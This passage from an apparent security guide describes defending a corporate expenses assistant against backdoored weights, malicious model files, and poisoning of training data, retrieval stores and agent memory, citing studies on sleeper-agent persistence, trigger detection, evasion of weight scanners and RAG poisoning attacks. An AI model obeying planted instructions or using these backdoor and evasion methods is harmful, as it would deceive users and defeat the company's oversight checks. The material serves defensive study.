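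When training ends, the pipeline signs an attestation that ties the new weights to the inputs. *Demo 3*, an online walkthrough, shows how to do this with existing tools, but it uses a single Python script to train the model and compute its accuracy. An engineer who can edit that script can also edit the score, so a company should run the tests in a second job, on claims that the engineer cannot change.

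Whoever supplied the data should not approve the release. A contractor who planted the "Larkfield offsite" tickets would know the trigger, and as approver could choose tests that avoid it or explain away an odd result. Even an honest supplier who misread the receipt policy when writing replies would probably misread it again when checking the model's answers. The pipeline can enforce the rule by rejecting approval from any account that the dataset's provenance statement lists as an author or editor. For the expenses assistant, that rules out the finance staff who answer tickets, so the approver might come from internal audit.

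### Malicious code in model files

A base model or adapter from a public hub may contain code that runs as soon as software loads the file, or a backdoor in its weights. Malware scanning is a first line of defence against the code, according to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), but it does not detect the backdoor, because backdoored weights are ordinary numbers.

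Scanners also miss some malicious code. In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) scanned 145,000 models uploaded to three hubs in spring 2026 and found 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face. One was presented as a version of the language model Qwen2, which should take up about 300 megabytes. Its weights file was 10 kilobytes and opened a connection that let an outsider control the computer. It was downloaded 108 times in three days, and none of the hub's scanners flagged it.

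Four scanners that read files without running them caught 29%, 56%, 80% and 93% of the 41 models. Many scanners check for a list of dangerous functions, so an attacker can evade them by using an unlisted function with the same effect or by compressing the file in a way the scanner cannot open. Ali and Case's own tool loads and runs each model in isolation and records what it does to the computer. It caught all 41, but only because the 41 were its own detections. In a fairer test on 10,000 of the models, the researchers also checked by hand everything the file scanners flagged. Eight models were malicious, and the new tool had found five of them. The file scanners had raised 565 alarms, 557 of them false. A company that downloads only a few models a year can use both methods and investigate every alarm.

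Some file formats, such as SafeTensors, store only weights and by design cannot run code. Formats that store a complete model are riskier, even when their makers advertise them as safe. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) reports six previously unknown flaws in software that loads such files, including in the "safe mode" of the Keras library. Each flaw let a crafted file run any code an attacker chose. The company should therefore prefer weights-only files and first load them on an isolated machine.

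### Whether further training removes a backdoor

The company will train the downloaded model further on its own clean tickets, which might remove a backdoor. The best-known early evidence comes from the 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*, in which Hubinger and colleagues built backdoored models and put them through the standard safety training of the time. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the backdoors survived and that training on adversarial examples made them harder to detect.

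Newer results are more mixed. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, gave coding agents a backdoor that uploaded a file of passwords when a certain comment appeared in the code. They then trained the agents in two stages, as a developer might, using fine-tuning on clean examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. They also tested a version that the attacker had trained further before release to make the backdoor last. This attacker knew what kind of work the agent would do but had not seen the developer's data.

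| Model size (weights) | Attack success rate at release | After clean fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | After both stages, if the attacker prepared the backdoor to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% | 36% |

Each figure comes from 100 test cases, so differences of one or two percentage points mean little. But clean fine-tuning clearly weakened the backdoors, and reinforcement learning did not remove what was left of them. Even a 7% success rate is dangerous if the attacker can keep trying. An attacker who submitted 20 claims would have about a 77% chance of at least one success, if the attempts were independent.

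A defender can also try to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, added a second backdoor to a poisoned model, then trained the model to ignore it. Adding the second backdoor erased the first about 56% of the time. Training the second one away then brought the original attack's success rate below 5% in 35 of 40 runs. In one model they examined internally, traces of the old trigger remained after its behaviour returned to normal. All the experiments used one model with 8 billion weights and, unlike Zhan and colleagues, the researchers had not prepared the original backdoors to last.

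*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists an attack in which a backdoor emerges only after the user fine-tunes the model. The company should therefore test the final weights, even if it tested the model it downloaded.

### Tests before release

General benchmarks are a weak test for backdoors. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. Average scores on four benchmarks stayed within roughly 2.5% of those of models fine-tuned without poisoned data. Scores on one benchmark, TruthfulQA, differed by up to 10%, but a company would need an unpoisoned version of its model for comparison to notice the difference.

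The company should run the new model and the previous release on the same few thousand past claims and read every case where the decision changed. A new policy will explain most changes, and the approver should look into the rest. The company should also write tests for decisions where a mistake costs money, such as claims without receipts, claims above a limit and payments to a new bank account.

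These tests can expose a backdoor only if the trigger appears in them. If a trigger occurs in a share *p* of prompts, the chance that *n* randomly chosen test prompts include it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| How often the trigger occurs | 1,000 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

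If a backdoor's trigger occurs in a fraction *p* of prompts, a test needs about 3/*p* prompts to have a 95% chance of including it at least once. For a trigger that occurs once in a thousand prompts, that is 3,000 prompts. If the backdoor works only 20% of the time when triggered, the chance of seeing it in those 3,000 prompts falls to about 45%.

Attackers can choose a phrase that nobody else uses. "Larkfield offsite" appears in no genuine claim, so *p* is zero for tests drawn from real claims, and running more of them will never find the phrase. Testing random phrases is little better. A list of 20,000 words makes 400 million ordered pairs, so a million random pairs would have a 0.25% chance of including the right one, even if both words were on the list.

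The company can take test phrases from its own fine-tuning data instead of guessing them, because any phrase that the model learned from the tickets must appear in them. At 150 words each, 6,212 tickets contain about 930,000 two-word phrases, so at most 93,000 different phrases can occur ten times or more. Software could insert each of these into a claim that the model should refuse, then retest any phrase that led to an approval.

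Hughes and colleagues tested a similar search. They ranked about 24,000 random tokens, plus the real trigger, by how often each caused the unwanted behaviour. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and was in the top three in 17. Because the researchers had put the trigger on the list, the result is encouraging for a company that can draw candidates from the training data, but not for one that has only a downloaded model. Three methods that built candidate phrases from scratch never found the trigger.

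Some random tokens also caused the unwanted behaviour, and in one safety classifier 97% of random tokens did. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme, calls such accidental weaknesses "natural" trojans. An approver does not need to decide whether a weakness is accidental, since an attacker could exploit it either way.

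### Finding triggers in a finished model

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft developed a scanner that needs neither the training data nor knowledge of the trigger. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the poisoned examples.

The scanner first gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and has it generate text from there, using 510 settings for choosing the next token. The output often includes fragments of training data. The scanner then collects strings that recur in the output and tries them in front of ordinary questions. It ranks them by three signs of a trigger: the rest of the prompt has little influence on how the model processes the string, the model becomes unusually certain of its next words, and its answer differs from its normal answer. Finally, it tests the ten best candidates for harmful behaviour.

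The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that had learned to repeat a fixed sentence, and flagged none of the 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the actual false-positive rate could be as high as about 20%. The scanner also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt contained a certain year. The last step needs a measure of harm suited to the task. For the expenses assistant, that might be the share of claims approved without a receipt.

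The scanner works best on triggers made of fixed words. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried a simple version of the scanner's first step on a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 outputs was related to Harry Potter, and it would not have set off the backdoor. Other triggers may be spread across several messages, according to *You Are the Trigger* (2026). Some may not need any change to the text, as in *MetaBackdoor*, which exploits how models encode word positions.

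Another approach is to check the weights for unusual patterns without running the model. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, classified every test adapter correctly for three models with 2 billion to 3 billion weights. They first needed 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each model to calibrate the detector, and they assumed that attackers would not try to evade it. This success may not carry over to larger models. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, a weight test separated clean from poisoned adapters perfectly at 1.5 billion weights, but at 7 billion it scored 0.65, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

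Attackers who know the test can also train a model to evade it. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) identified part of the trigger from the weights alone for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in small models. When Khilar trained backdoored models with a penalty for showing the pattern the method detects, the method failed on all of them, and the backdoors still worked every time. Khilar also cites proofs that, for some kinds of network, an attacker who constructs the weights directly can hide a backdoor from any efficient test. A clean scan is therefore a reason to continue with the release, but it doesn't justify letting the model make unlimited payments.

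### Staged release and rollback

For the first week, the new model could assess every claim alongside the old one without issuing payments, while staff review the claims where the two models differ. It could then handle a random 5% of claims, and later all of them. A backdoor can go undetected throughout, because the attacker can wait until the release is complete to use it. But a gradual release limits the damage if the attacker acts early. Of forty Larkfield claims, only about two would reach the new model at the 5% stage.

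Monitoring should continue after the full release. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes monitors that read a model's internal activity. In laboratory sleeper agents, they detected with high accuracy when the model was about to misbehave, without being given the trigger. These results do not establish how well the monitors would work against an attacker who trained the model to evade them.

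To roll back quickly, the company keeps the previous weights together with the tokenizer, settings and standing instructions that worked with them, and staff practise switching back. It should keep several older versions, because the previous one may have been trained on the same poisoned tickets.

### Training continuously on logs and ratings

If the company instead retrained the assistant every week on its production logs and user ratings, every user would supply training data, and a user who rated an answer would also be approving it as an example. A weekly schedule also gives attackers more chances. With a limit of five tickets per employee in each batch, one account could plant forty in eight weeks, so the limit has to cover all batches combined.

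Comparing each model only with the previous week's can miss gradual changes. If the test allows approvals without receipts to rise by half a percentage point each week, the rate could rise by 26 points in a year. The company should also compare every new model with one fixed, older version.

The assistant's mistakes can become training data too. If it wrongly approves a Larkfield claim and the log records the approval as correct, next week's model will learn from the mistake. The company could hold logs back for a month, until audits and disputes have come in, and train only on decisions that a person has confirmed. If it cannot run the full release tests every week, it should retrain less often.

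## Controlling what enters a retrieval store or an agent's memory

A new document can change the expenses assistant's answers minutes after it enters the retrieval store. No training run or release test comes in between, so the company has to do most of its checking as documents arrive.

### From a file to a searchable passage

Suppose a hotel chain emails the finance team a PDF of agreed room rates, and the team wants the assistant to use it. Software collects the file, extracts its text, splits it into passages, computes an embedding for each passage and writes everything to the index. The company can place a control at each step.

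| Step | Control | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting the file | Write permission for a few named accounts; a check on who sent the file, by signature if it has one | False statements from the genuine sender; edits by an insider with write permission |
| Extracting the text | Removal of text that a human reader would not see | False statements in plain sight |
| Splitting into passages | Quarantine until a second person has read the passages | Falsehoods that the reader does not recognise |
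| Computing embeddings | A rule that only released passages go in; a digest check on the embedding model | Anything the reader released by mistake |
| Writing to the index | A version record on every passage; removal of the old version in the same operation | Copies of the old text elsewhere, such as in summaries |

Few business documents carry a signature. If this agreement doesn't, the finance team can download it from the chain's customer portal, which is better evidence of its origin than the sender's name on an email.

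A PDF can contain white letters on a white background or type too small to read, and extraction software picks up both. *RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) reports that an attack toolkit called PhantomText succeeded 74.4% of the time with hidden text. To remove such text, the company can turn each page into an image, run character recognition on it, and drop any extracted words that the image does not show. This will also remove some harmless text, such as picture descriptions for blind readers.

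The second person should read the passages rather than the PDF, because splitting can change the meaning. If "no receipt is needed" ends one passage and "for taxi fares under €10" begins the next, the assistant may retrieve only the first and approve claims it should refuse, even though nobody has attacked the document.

### Permission to read and permission to influence

Most document systems control who may read a file. A retrieval store also needs rules about which files an assistant may use to answer which questions. For example, the assistant has to read a hotel chain's PDF to say what breakfast costs at its hotels. But it should not use that PDF to determine how much the company reimburses, even if the PDF says that corporate guests may claim €400 for dinner.

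The company can label each passage with the subjects on which its source has authority. When the assistant decides a reimbursement claim, it would search only passages whose source has authority over reimbursement, all of which come from the finance team's policies. It could still search the PDF to answer questions about hotels.

Employees need the same distinction. Everyone may read the travel policy, and many people can save files to shared folders. If the software indexes everything in those folders, anyone who can save files there can change what the assistant tells everyone else.

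### How little research covers admission

Researchers have studied attacks on retrieval stores far more than ways to keep poisoned documents out. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts 135 studies by the point at which each attack or defence first acts. Of the 64 attack papers, 42 cover attacks that plant or alter content before retrieval. Only 4 of the 56 defence papers cover defences that act at that stage, while 19 deal with who may read the documents or infer what is in them.

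The researchers searched five academic databases for studies from May 2020 to April 2026 that mentioned both RAG and security in the title or abstract. The search returned 17,256 records, or 8,262 after they removed duplicates and entries without abstracts. They used a language model to screen the titles and abstracts, which left 636 records. Merging different versions of the same paper reduced these to 617, and full-text screening with the same model left 552 eligible papers. Experts then chose 132 of these and added three found through related work.

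The experts left out three quarters of the eligible papers, so the ratio of 42 to 4 partly reflects their choices. It also depends on counting each paper only once. For example, the survey lists RAGShield among defences that act after retrieval, although it also checks signatures when documents arrive. But two of the four early defences trace a bad answer back to the passages behind it, which helps only after the harm is done. That leaves two papers mainly about provenance or admission, so the imbalance is probably real even if the exact figures are uncertain.

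### A manifest check with a way around it

*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (Yingyan He, 2026) tested a manifest check on an assistant that answers questions about UK building rules. The assistant used LightRAG, an open-source program that retrieves from an ordinary collection of passages and from a graph of things and the relationships between them, such as escape stairs and their minimum width. The graph includes short descriptions that a language model writes during indexing.

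The index held two official volumes, split into 850 passages. The check looked up each retrieved passage's source in a manifest of approved files and digests, and ranked passages from unlisted files so low that they never reached the model. The thesis tested the check on 72 questions, three times each, after planting documents that made conflicting claims about which rules applied. Without a defence, 15.7% of the answers gave the attacker's value and left out the correct one. With the check, this fell to 2.3%. Accuracy on the attacked questions rose from 42% to 86%, and the assistant refused none of them.

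The attacks that still worked appear to have come through the graph. LightRAG's language model had read the planted documents during indexing and merged text from several documents into descriptions that did not record their sources. Yingyan He captured the assistant's full context three times for each of two affected questions. The false claim appeared in the graph descriptions all six times and never in the retrieved passages.

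Text from a genuine document also got past the manifest check through the graph. The thesis added a real 2026 amendment to the index but left it off the manifest, then asked 20 questions that depended on it. The assistant answered 17 correctly, compared with 16 when the amendment was on the manifest and 3 when it was not in the index. Leaving the amendment off the manifest didn't reduce accuracy because the check wasn't keeping its text out. For 14 of the 16 questions where the amendment's wording was distinctive enough to recognise, that wording had reached the model through the graph.

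Yingyan He therefore recommends enforcing admission checks before documents are indexed, and limiting the right to add documents to a privileged role. The experiments cover one program, one answering model and a small index, so the share of attacks that would get through a graph in other setups is unknown. But any store that uses a model to write summaries or descriptions during indexing could have the same gap.

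### Changed figures from a trusted editor

As with signed training data, a provenance check offers no protection against an insider with a valid signing key, Patil argues. The travel policy's editor could change the dinner limit from €40 to €400 and sign the new version. Filters that look for unusual embeddings would miss the change too. Patil made 174 changes to figures in passages written like US government documents. Raising a tax deduction from $15,000 to $65,000 produced an embedding whose cosine similarity to the original was 0.9998, where 1 means the two point in the same direction. At the strictest threshold in the test, a filter would have flagged at most three of the 174 changes.

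The paper offers a mathematical explanation. Suppose an embedding is the average of the representations of a passage's *n* tokens, and the figure takes up *t* of them. If *B* is the largest change in any one token's representation, then

shift in the embedding ≤ (t / n) × B

For a two-token figure in a 200-token passage, the shift is at most 1% of *B*, however large the amount of money. This proof assumes that changing the figure doesn't change any other token's representation. Modern embedding models compute each token's representation from the whole passage, so the measurements are better evidence than the proof.

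RAGShield extracts each figure together with what it refers to, such as the standard deduction for a single filer, and compares it with the figure for the same item in other sources. If the figures disagree, it blocks the passage. It also flags changes at unusual times of year, since US tax figures normally change on a known schedule. On 2,742 passages from the US tax agency's publications, it caught all 430 attacks, while a filter based on embeddings missed 82% of them.

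Patil generated those attacks in a way that favoured the defence. Each one altered a figure that appeared in at least two places, so the software always had a conflicting copy to compare it with. Only 86 of the 199 items that the software could identify met that condition, so it would have had nothing to compare for the other 113. The test for false positives used 100 encyclopedia passages with no government figures, so it does not show how often the software would block a genuine change. Patil also evaded the software in 43 of 139 attempts by spelling figures out, writing "$15.5K", or giving a percentage of last year's amount.

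The expenses company could still use the idea. If the staff handbook and the claim form both give the dinner limit as €40, software can flag a policy that sets it at €400. It would also flag a genuine rise to €45 until someone updated the handbook.

### The cost to genuine updates

A manifest check can't distinguish a new policy from a planted one, because neither is on the list. The company should enforce the check before indexing, but the assistant then can't retrieve a genuine update until somebody approves it. The LightRAG test gives an idea of how much this delay could reduce accuracy, since the assistant answered only 3 of 20 questions correctly when the amendment was missing.

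Letting in anything that looks like an update would be worse. Yingyan He also planted three invented amendment notices, and all 18 answers about them repeated the false figure and said it had replaced the original. Many also gave the true figure but described it as the old rule.

The company can instead give genuine updates a faster route, in which the policy's owner submits the new version from a verified account and a named colleague approves it within a day. Until the colleague approves it, the assistant can send a person any claims that depend on the changed section.

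Another option is to make new items searchable for a short time while checks are under way. In the scheme that Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose in *Bounded Provisional Visibility*, each item becomes visible at once but has a deadline. If the checker hasn't approved it by then, the software hides it, and a later approval brings it back. A separate timer enforces the deadline, so a long queue of unchecked items cannot delay it. The time for which an unchecked item can appear in searches therefore has a limit:

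exposure ≤ T + δ

Here T is the deadline and δ is the time the search system takes to act on it.

The researchers tested the scheme on posts from online discussion groups, with more new items than the checker could handle. In the median run, searches returned poisoned text 49 times with no checking and 34 times when items stayed visible until the checker reached them. A one-second deadline reduced the count to 7. Checking every item before release prevented all these retrievals but kept harmless items out of search for 6.3 seconds, compared with 3 milliseconds under the deadline scheme. However, the deadline later hid all six harmless items in each run before the checker reached them, typically for about five seconds.

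The deadline no longer offers protection after approval. The checker in the study caught 125 of 128 poisoned items of the kind it was built to find, but only 4 of 64 of another kind. It also refused 65 of 320 harmless items (20%).

A travel policy changes a few times a year, so the company loses little by checking it before release. Making items visible before they are checked makes more sense for something like notices of cancelled flights, which are useless a day late. If a person checks them, the deadline for each check would have to be hours instead of seconds, and poisoned items could stay visible for that long.

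### Agents that search the open web

If an employee asks what a hotel room in Lisbon normally costs, the assistant may search the web and read pages that the company cannot quarantine. Strangers can add text to many of these pages, and on a discussion site they need only a free account to do so. To poison the company's own store, an attacker must first find a way to write to it.

The attacker does have to guess which pages the agent will read. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, found that the same few pages kept coming up for differently worded questions on a topic, which makes guessing easier. They used 176 questions on 11 topics to study agents that run many searches and write a report with citations. Between 17% and 23% of the addresses that three open-source agents retrieved were on sites such as Reddit, YouTube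 and Wikipedia.

The researchers then intercepted the agents' search results and added about 13 words promoting an invented product or business to the summary of one popular page. They did not alter any real page. Depending on the agent, that page came up in 57% to 76% of runs, and 22% to 37% of all reports mentioned the invented name. When the agents read whole discussion threads and the planted text made up less than 4% of what they retrieved, the name still appeared in 30% to 53% of the reports for which a page containing planted text came up.

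Filters that look for odd writing made things worse, because the planted text was more fluent than ordinary posts. Blocking the entire sites stopped the attack. Zhang and colleagues consider the drawbacks of blocking serious, but average report quality fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They point out that their scores would not capture the loss of first-hand experience. For a company whose assistant needs hotel prices and exchange rates, blocking these sites seems worthwhile.

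The researchers did not attack commercial agents, because that would have meant posting false text on real sites. But they found that 12.1% of the citations in Google's Gemini Deep Research were to user-written pages, compared with 0.4% for OpenAI's equivalent. After an early version of the paper appeared, moderators of Reddit groups on medical supplements said that people were already trying such attacks on their groups. In a follow-up simulation with 460 questions about supplements, 10% of the reports from one of the open-source agents recommended a compound that does not exist.

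### Memory as a store the system writes itself

An agent's memory is a retrieval store with no submission process. After a conversation, software or the model selects what to keep, and the agent retrieves it in a later conversation. If the assistant searches the web and saves what it learned, text from the open web enters a store inside the company.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes an email that falsely says the user wants copies of outgoing invoices sent to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent with memory may save the instruction as the user's preference and leak every later invoice, even after the email has left its context.

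A false memory does harm only if the system saves it, retrieves it later and acts on it (*Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*, 2026). Many systems summarise or rewrite what they save, so a search for the attacker's exact words may find nothing.

Deleting the first false entry may not be enough either. When an agent acts on a false memory, it may save a note about what it did, and that note carries the false instruction forward. Yang and colleagues tracked this spread in five memory systems across 155 task sequences. They added the attacker's text to a single tool result and counted only what happened in later sessions. Every system was susceptible, but to very different degrees. Tailoring the text to a particular system raised the attack's success by about 2% to 31%.

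In another benchmark, *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), six kinds of attack succeeded 50.46% of the time on average. They worked better on agents that read and wrote memory more freely, and existing defences against prompt injection stopped only some of them. In the experiments in *Hidden in Memory* (2026), outside documents made the commercial assistants ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini save invented facts about their users.

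Microsoft (2026) found 31 companies trying to plant promotional instructions in the memory of users' AI assistants through "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking a button opens the visitor's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request to summarize the page and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Researchers found 50 such prompts in 60 days of links from email traffic and traced the technique to free tools that add these buttons to a site.

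Microsoft counted attempts, not successes, and found that results varied between assistants and over time. Every case involved an ordinary business trying to get assistants to recommend it. In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji of the security company Conscia says more harmful uses still come mainly from researchers' demonstrations. Kasabji advises recording each memory's source and date, and making unverified memories expire. If the assistant rewrites a memory, the new entry should keep the old expiry date, or each use of a false memory could postpone its expiry.

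### Trust labels on derived text

A trust label records how far the source of a piece of data is trusted, in a form that software can enforce. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) bases the label on how the text arrived. Users' messages and system settings get a high label, while web pages and tool results get a low one. Whoever writes an entry may lower its label but cannot raise it above the writer's own label. Software can assign the label without judging the content because the label does not indicate whether the content is true.

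Prompts from "Summarize with AI" buttons arrive as if the user had typed them, so this scheme would wrongly give them a high label unless the software treated text from a link as coming from the website.

Summaries raise a harder problem. Suppose the assistant condenses the travel policy and a hotel's email into one note, which says that guests at the Larkfield need no receipts. If the note gets a high label because the company's own assistant wrote it, the hotel's claim has become company policy. The safe rule is to give derived text the lowest label among its sources:

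label(summary) = min(label(source 1), …, label(source n))

The operating-system researcher's name for this is a low-water-mark policy, which *ClawMMU* (2026) traces to work by Biba in 1977.

*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) reports a minimal test in which a coding assistant read a false claim that a project had moved to a different database. With no defence, the claim changed the assistant's answer every time. It never did when the memory system limited the influence of low-trust sources. The experimenters then passed the same claim through a trusted tool, and it succeeded every time because it received the tool's high-trust label. Keeping the original source's label brought the success rate back to zero. The paper leaves the hard part, tracking sources through every tool, to future work. The defence also made the assistant ignore a genuine correction from a low-trust source.

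The same rule would have exposed the gap in LightRAG, whose graph descriptions summarize several documents. A description based partly on a planted document would have received that document's low label.

Applying the rule to whole conversations soon makes everything untrusted. One hotel email among fifty messages would lower the label of every note the assistant saved that day. *AgentKernel* (2026) instead identifies which parts of the conversation support each note and bases the note's label on those parts alone. This keeps more notes usable, but misidentifying a note's source could give a false claim a high label. Labels also need protection from anyone who can edit the store, so *MemLineage* (2026) signs each label together with its entry and keeps the label across sessions.

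Some low-trust notes are true and useful, so the company needs a way to promote them. *PerMIT* (2026) allows this only by showing a person the exact text and asking for confirmation. If the person confirms it, the system creates a new, trusted entry and leaves the original unchanged. For a note about receipts, that person should be the policy's owner, because the employee who filed the claim would benefit from confirming a false note.

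## Limiting the effect of poisoned passages when a question is answered

Some poisoned passages will get past admission checks, and most web pages that an assistant reads never go through any. The remaining defences work between an employee's question and the assistant's answer, either removing suspicious passages from the search results or limiting how far one passage can change the answer. Many of them look nearly perfect in published tests, but studies from 2026 show that the tests were often too easy.

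### Being retrieved and steering the answer

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) gave the first full statement of the two conditions a poisoned passage must meet. The system must retrieve it, which requires its embedding to be close to the question's, and it must lead the model to give the attacker's answer. The paper judged the second condition by whether the passage would produce that answer if it were the only one the model saw. A defence has to prevent only one of the two. For example, a passage with the false €400 dinner limit succeeds if it ranks near the top for "How much can I claim for dinner?" and the assistant then answers €400.

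In the main test, the attacker could add passages to the store but could not read it, query the model or examine the retrieval software. The store held 2,681,468 unpoisoned passages. When the attacker added five poisoned passages for each question, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the target questions from Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions. A large store gives little protection, because poisoned passages compete for retrieval only with passages on the same subject.

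However, the system gave the model only five passages per question, so the poisoned ones could fill all five places. Such a test shows whether a model accepts the text it is given, but reveals little about how it handles conflicting evidence. Later attacks use a single poisoned passage, which the model receives alongside unpoisoned ones. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced one called CorruptRAG, which presents the correct answer as out of date. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) tested another, in which the passage mentions the correct answer and dismisses it.

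DenialRAG succeeded on 86% to 94% of questions with Mistral-7B, a small open model, and on 31% to 44% with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 was more vulnerable to CorruptRAG, which succeeded on 69% to 91% of the same questions. No attack was the strongest on all eight models, so a supplier that tests against only one may have picked an attack that is weak against its model. None of the eight models is among today's most capable.

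### What each defence assumes

The simplest defences remove passages that look odd. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) describes a filter called RAGuard, which measures how predictable the parts of a passage are. It also flags passages that are unusually similar to the question, since an attacker has to make a passage similar to get it retrieved. Like the outlier filters for training data, it assumes that poison looks unusual. (A separate defence, *RAGuard* (2026), shares the name, and its developers have yet to test it against PoisonedRAG.)

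TrustRAG, a defence from 2025, groups the retrieved passages by their embeddings and removes suspiciously tight groups. It then has the model compare the remaining passages with what it already knows. TrustRAG assumes that the attacker plants several similar passages, or that the model knows enough to notice a false one. Neither assumption holds for a single poisoned passage about one company's dinner limit, because one passage forms no group and the model has no independent knowledge of the limit. When Zhurekbay and colleagues ran the DenialRAG attack against GPT-4o-mini on HotpotQA, a set of questions that often need facts from two documents, TrustRAG lowered the attack's success rate only from 87% to 62%.

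ReliabilityRAG uses a second model to check which passages contradict each other, then keeps the largest set without a contradiction. This works if honest passages are in the majority. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, tested their own version of this check with five poisoned passages and ten search results for each question. It missed 93.5% of the poisoned passages and removed 45.8% of the honest ones. The five poisoned passages agreed with one another, so they could easily form the largest consistent set. The original software may do better.

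Other methods give more weight to passages from trusted sources. A company with good provenance statements has the information to do this, but published attacks offer little evidence on how well it works. Three of the four attacks that Kumar and Sahaym reproduced do not specify a source for the poison, so the researchers had to invent the sources.

### Answering from separate passages

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, which divides the retrieved passages into groups and has the model answer from each group separately. A poisoned passage can then affect only its own group's answer.

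Combining free-text answers is the difficult part. One version counts each keyword once per answer, keeps the keywords that many answers share, and has the model write a final answer from those alone. The other combines the probabilities the model gives each possible next token. A probability cannot exceed 1, which limits how much any one group can contribute.

A simple vote shows when this works. Suppose the assistant retrieves ten passages and answers the dinner question from each one separately. Passages that do not mention a dinner limit cast no vote, and the model reads the others correctly. Let *u* be the number of honest passages that give the right limit, and *m* the number that the attacker adds. There are only ten places, so in the worst case each added passage pushes out a useful one. The right answer is certain to win if

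u − m > m, or m < u / 2

| Useful honest passages at first | Poisoned passages added | Votes for €40 | Votes for €400 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 6 | 1 | €40 |
| 7 | 3 | 4 | 3 | €40 |
| 7 | 4 | 3 | 4 | €400 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | €40 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | €400 |

The last row shows the usual situation in a company, where only one policy states the limit. Seven or eight of the ten passages might be about hotels and flights, and these add no votes against the attacker's answer. Xiang and colleagues do not attempt a guarantee for such questions, because even a person could not find the right answer from those passages alone.

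The arithmetic is the same if someone edits a legitimate passage instead of adding one. If the staff handbook and the claim form still give the limit as €40, they outvote an altered policy two to one. As with RAGShield's comparison of figures, a genuine increase in the limit would also be outvoted until someone updated the other documents.

RobustRAG can guarantee correct answers to only a minority of questions, but the guarantee holds even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for an ordinary system. It could guarantee a correct answer to 38% of the questions. The main tests allowed one malicious passage among ten. In the attacks that Xiang and colleagues ran, RobustRAG reduced the attack success rate from over 90% to about 10%.

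RobustRAG also did well against DenialRAG, which succeeded on 3% to 19% of questions in two of the three question sets, depending on the model. On the third, HotpotQA, it succeeded on 10% to 42%. Separating passages may do harm there, because the model can't combine two facts that it never sees together. But when a system does combine passages, an attacker can spread a false claim over several that each look harmless. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this attack in *InceptionRAG* and found that isolating documents was an effective remedy.

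### The question copied into the poison

The code released with PoisonedRAG begins every poisoned passage with the exact target question. Real documents rarely contain an employee's exact question, so a filter can score well on these passages by detecting the copied question, even if it would miss the same false claim in a passage without the question.

Kumar and Sahaym surveyed 21 published evaluations of defences to see how common this was. Eight used poison that contained the question. Five used poison that stood out in another way, such as repeating a fragment up to ten times or differing in length from every honest passage. Two used neither kind, and the published material for the other six did not give enough detail to tell.

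They then deleted the copied question from PoisonedRAG's own passages and changed nothing else. The system still retrieved 93% of the edited passages from a store of about 24,000 documents, so the attack remained viable. Their version of the 2025 RAGuard filter missed 19.1% of the poisoned passages when the question was included and 76.3% when it was removed. A simple check that looked only for the copied question caught every original passage but missed 88.2% of the edited ones.

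TrustRAG's clustering step works almost as well when the poisoned passages don't include the question. Kumar and Sahaym ran the released code on ten passages per question and found that it removed 99.6% of the poisoned passages when they included the question and 98.0% when they didn't. The step relies instead on the five poisoned passages resembling one another. When Kumar and Sahaym kept only the five highest-ranked passages, all five were poisoned for 86 of 100 questions, and TrustRAG removed every passage for 84. That stops the attack, but the employee doesn't get an answer based on the company's documents.

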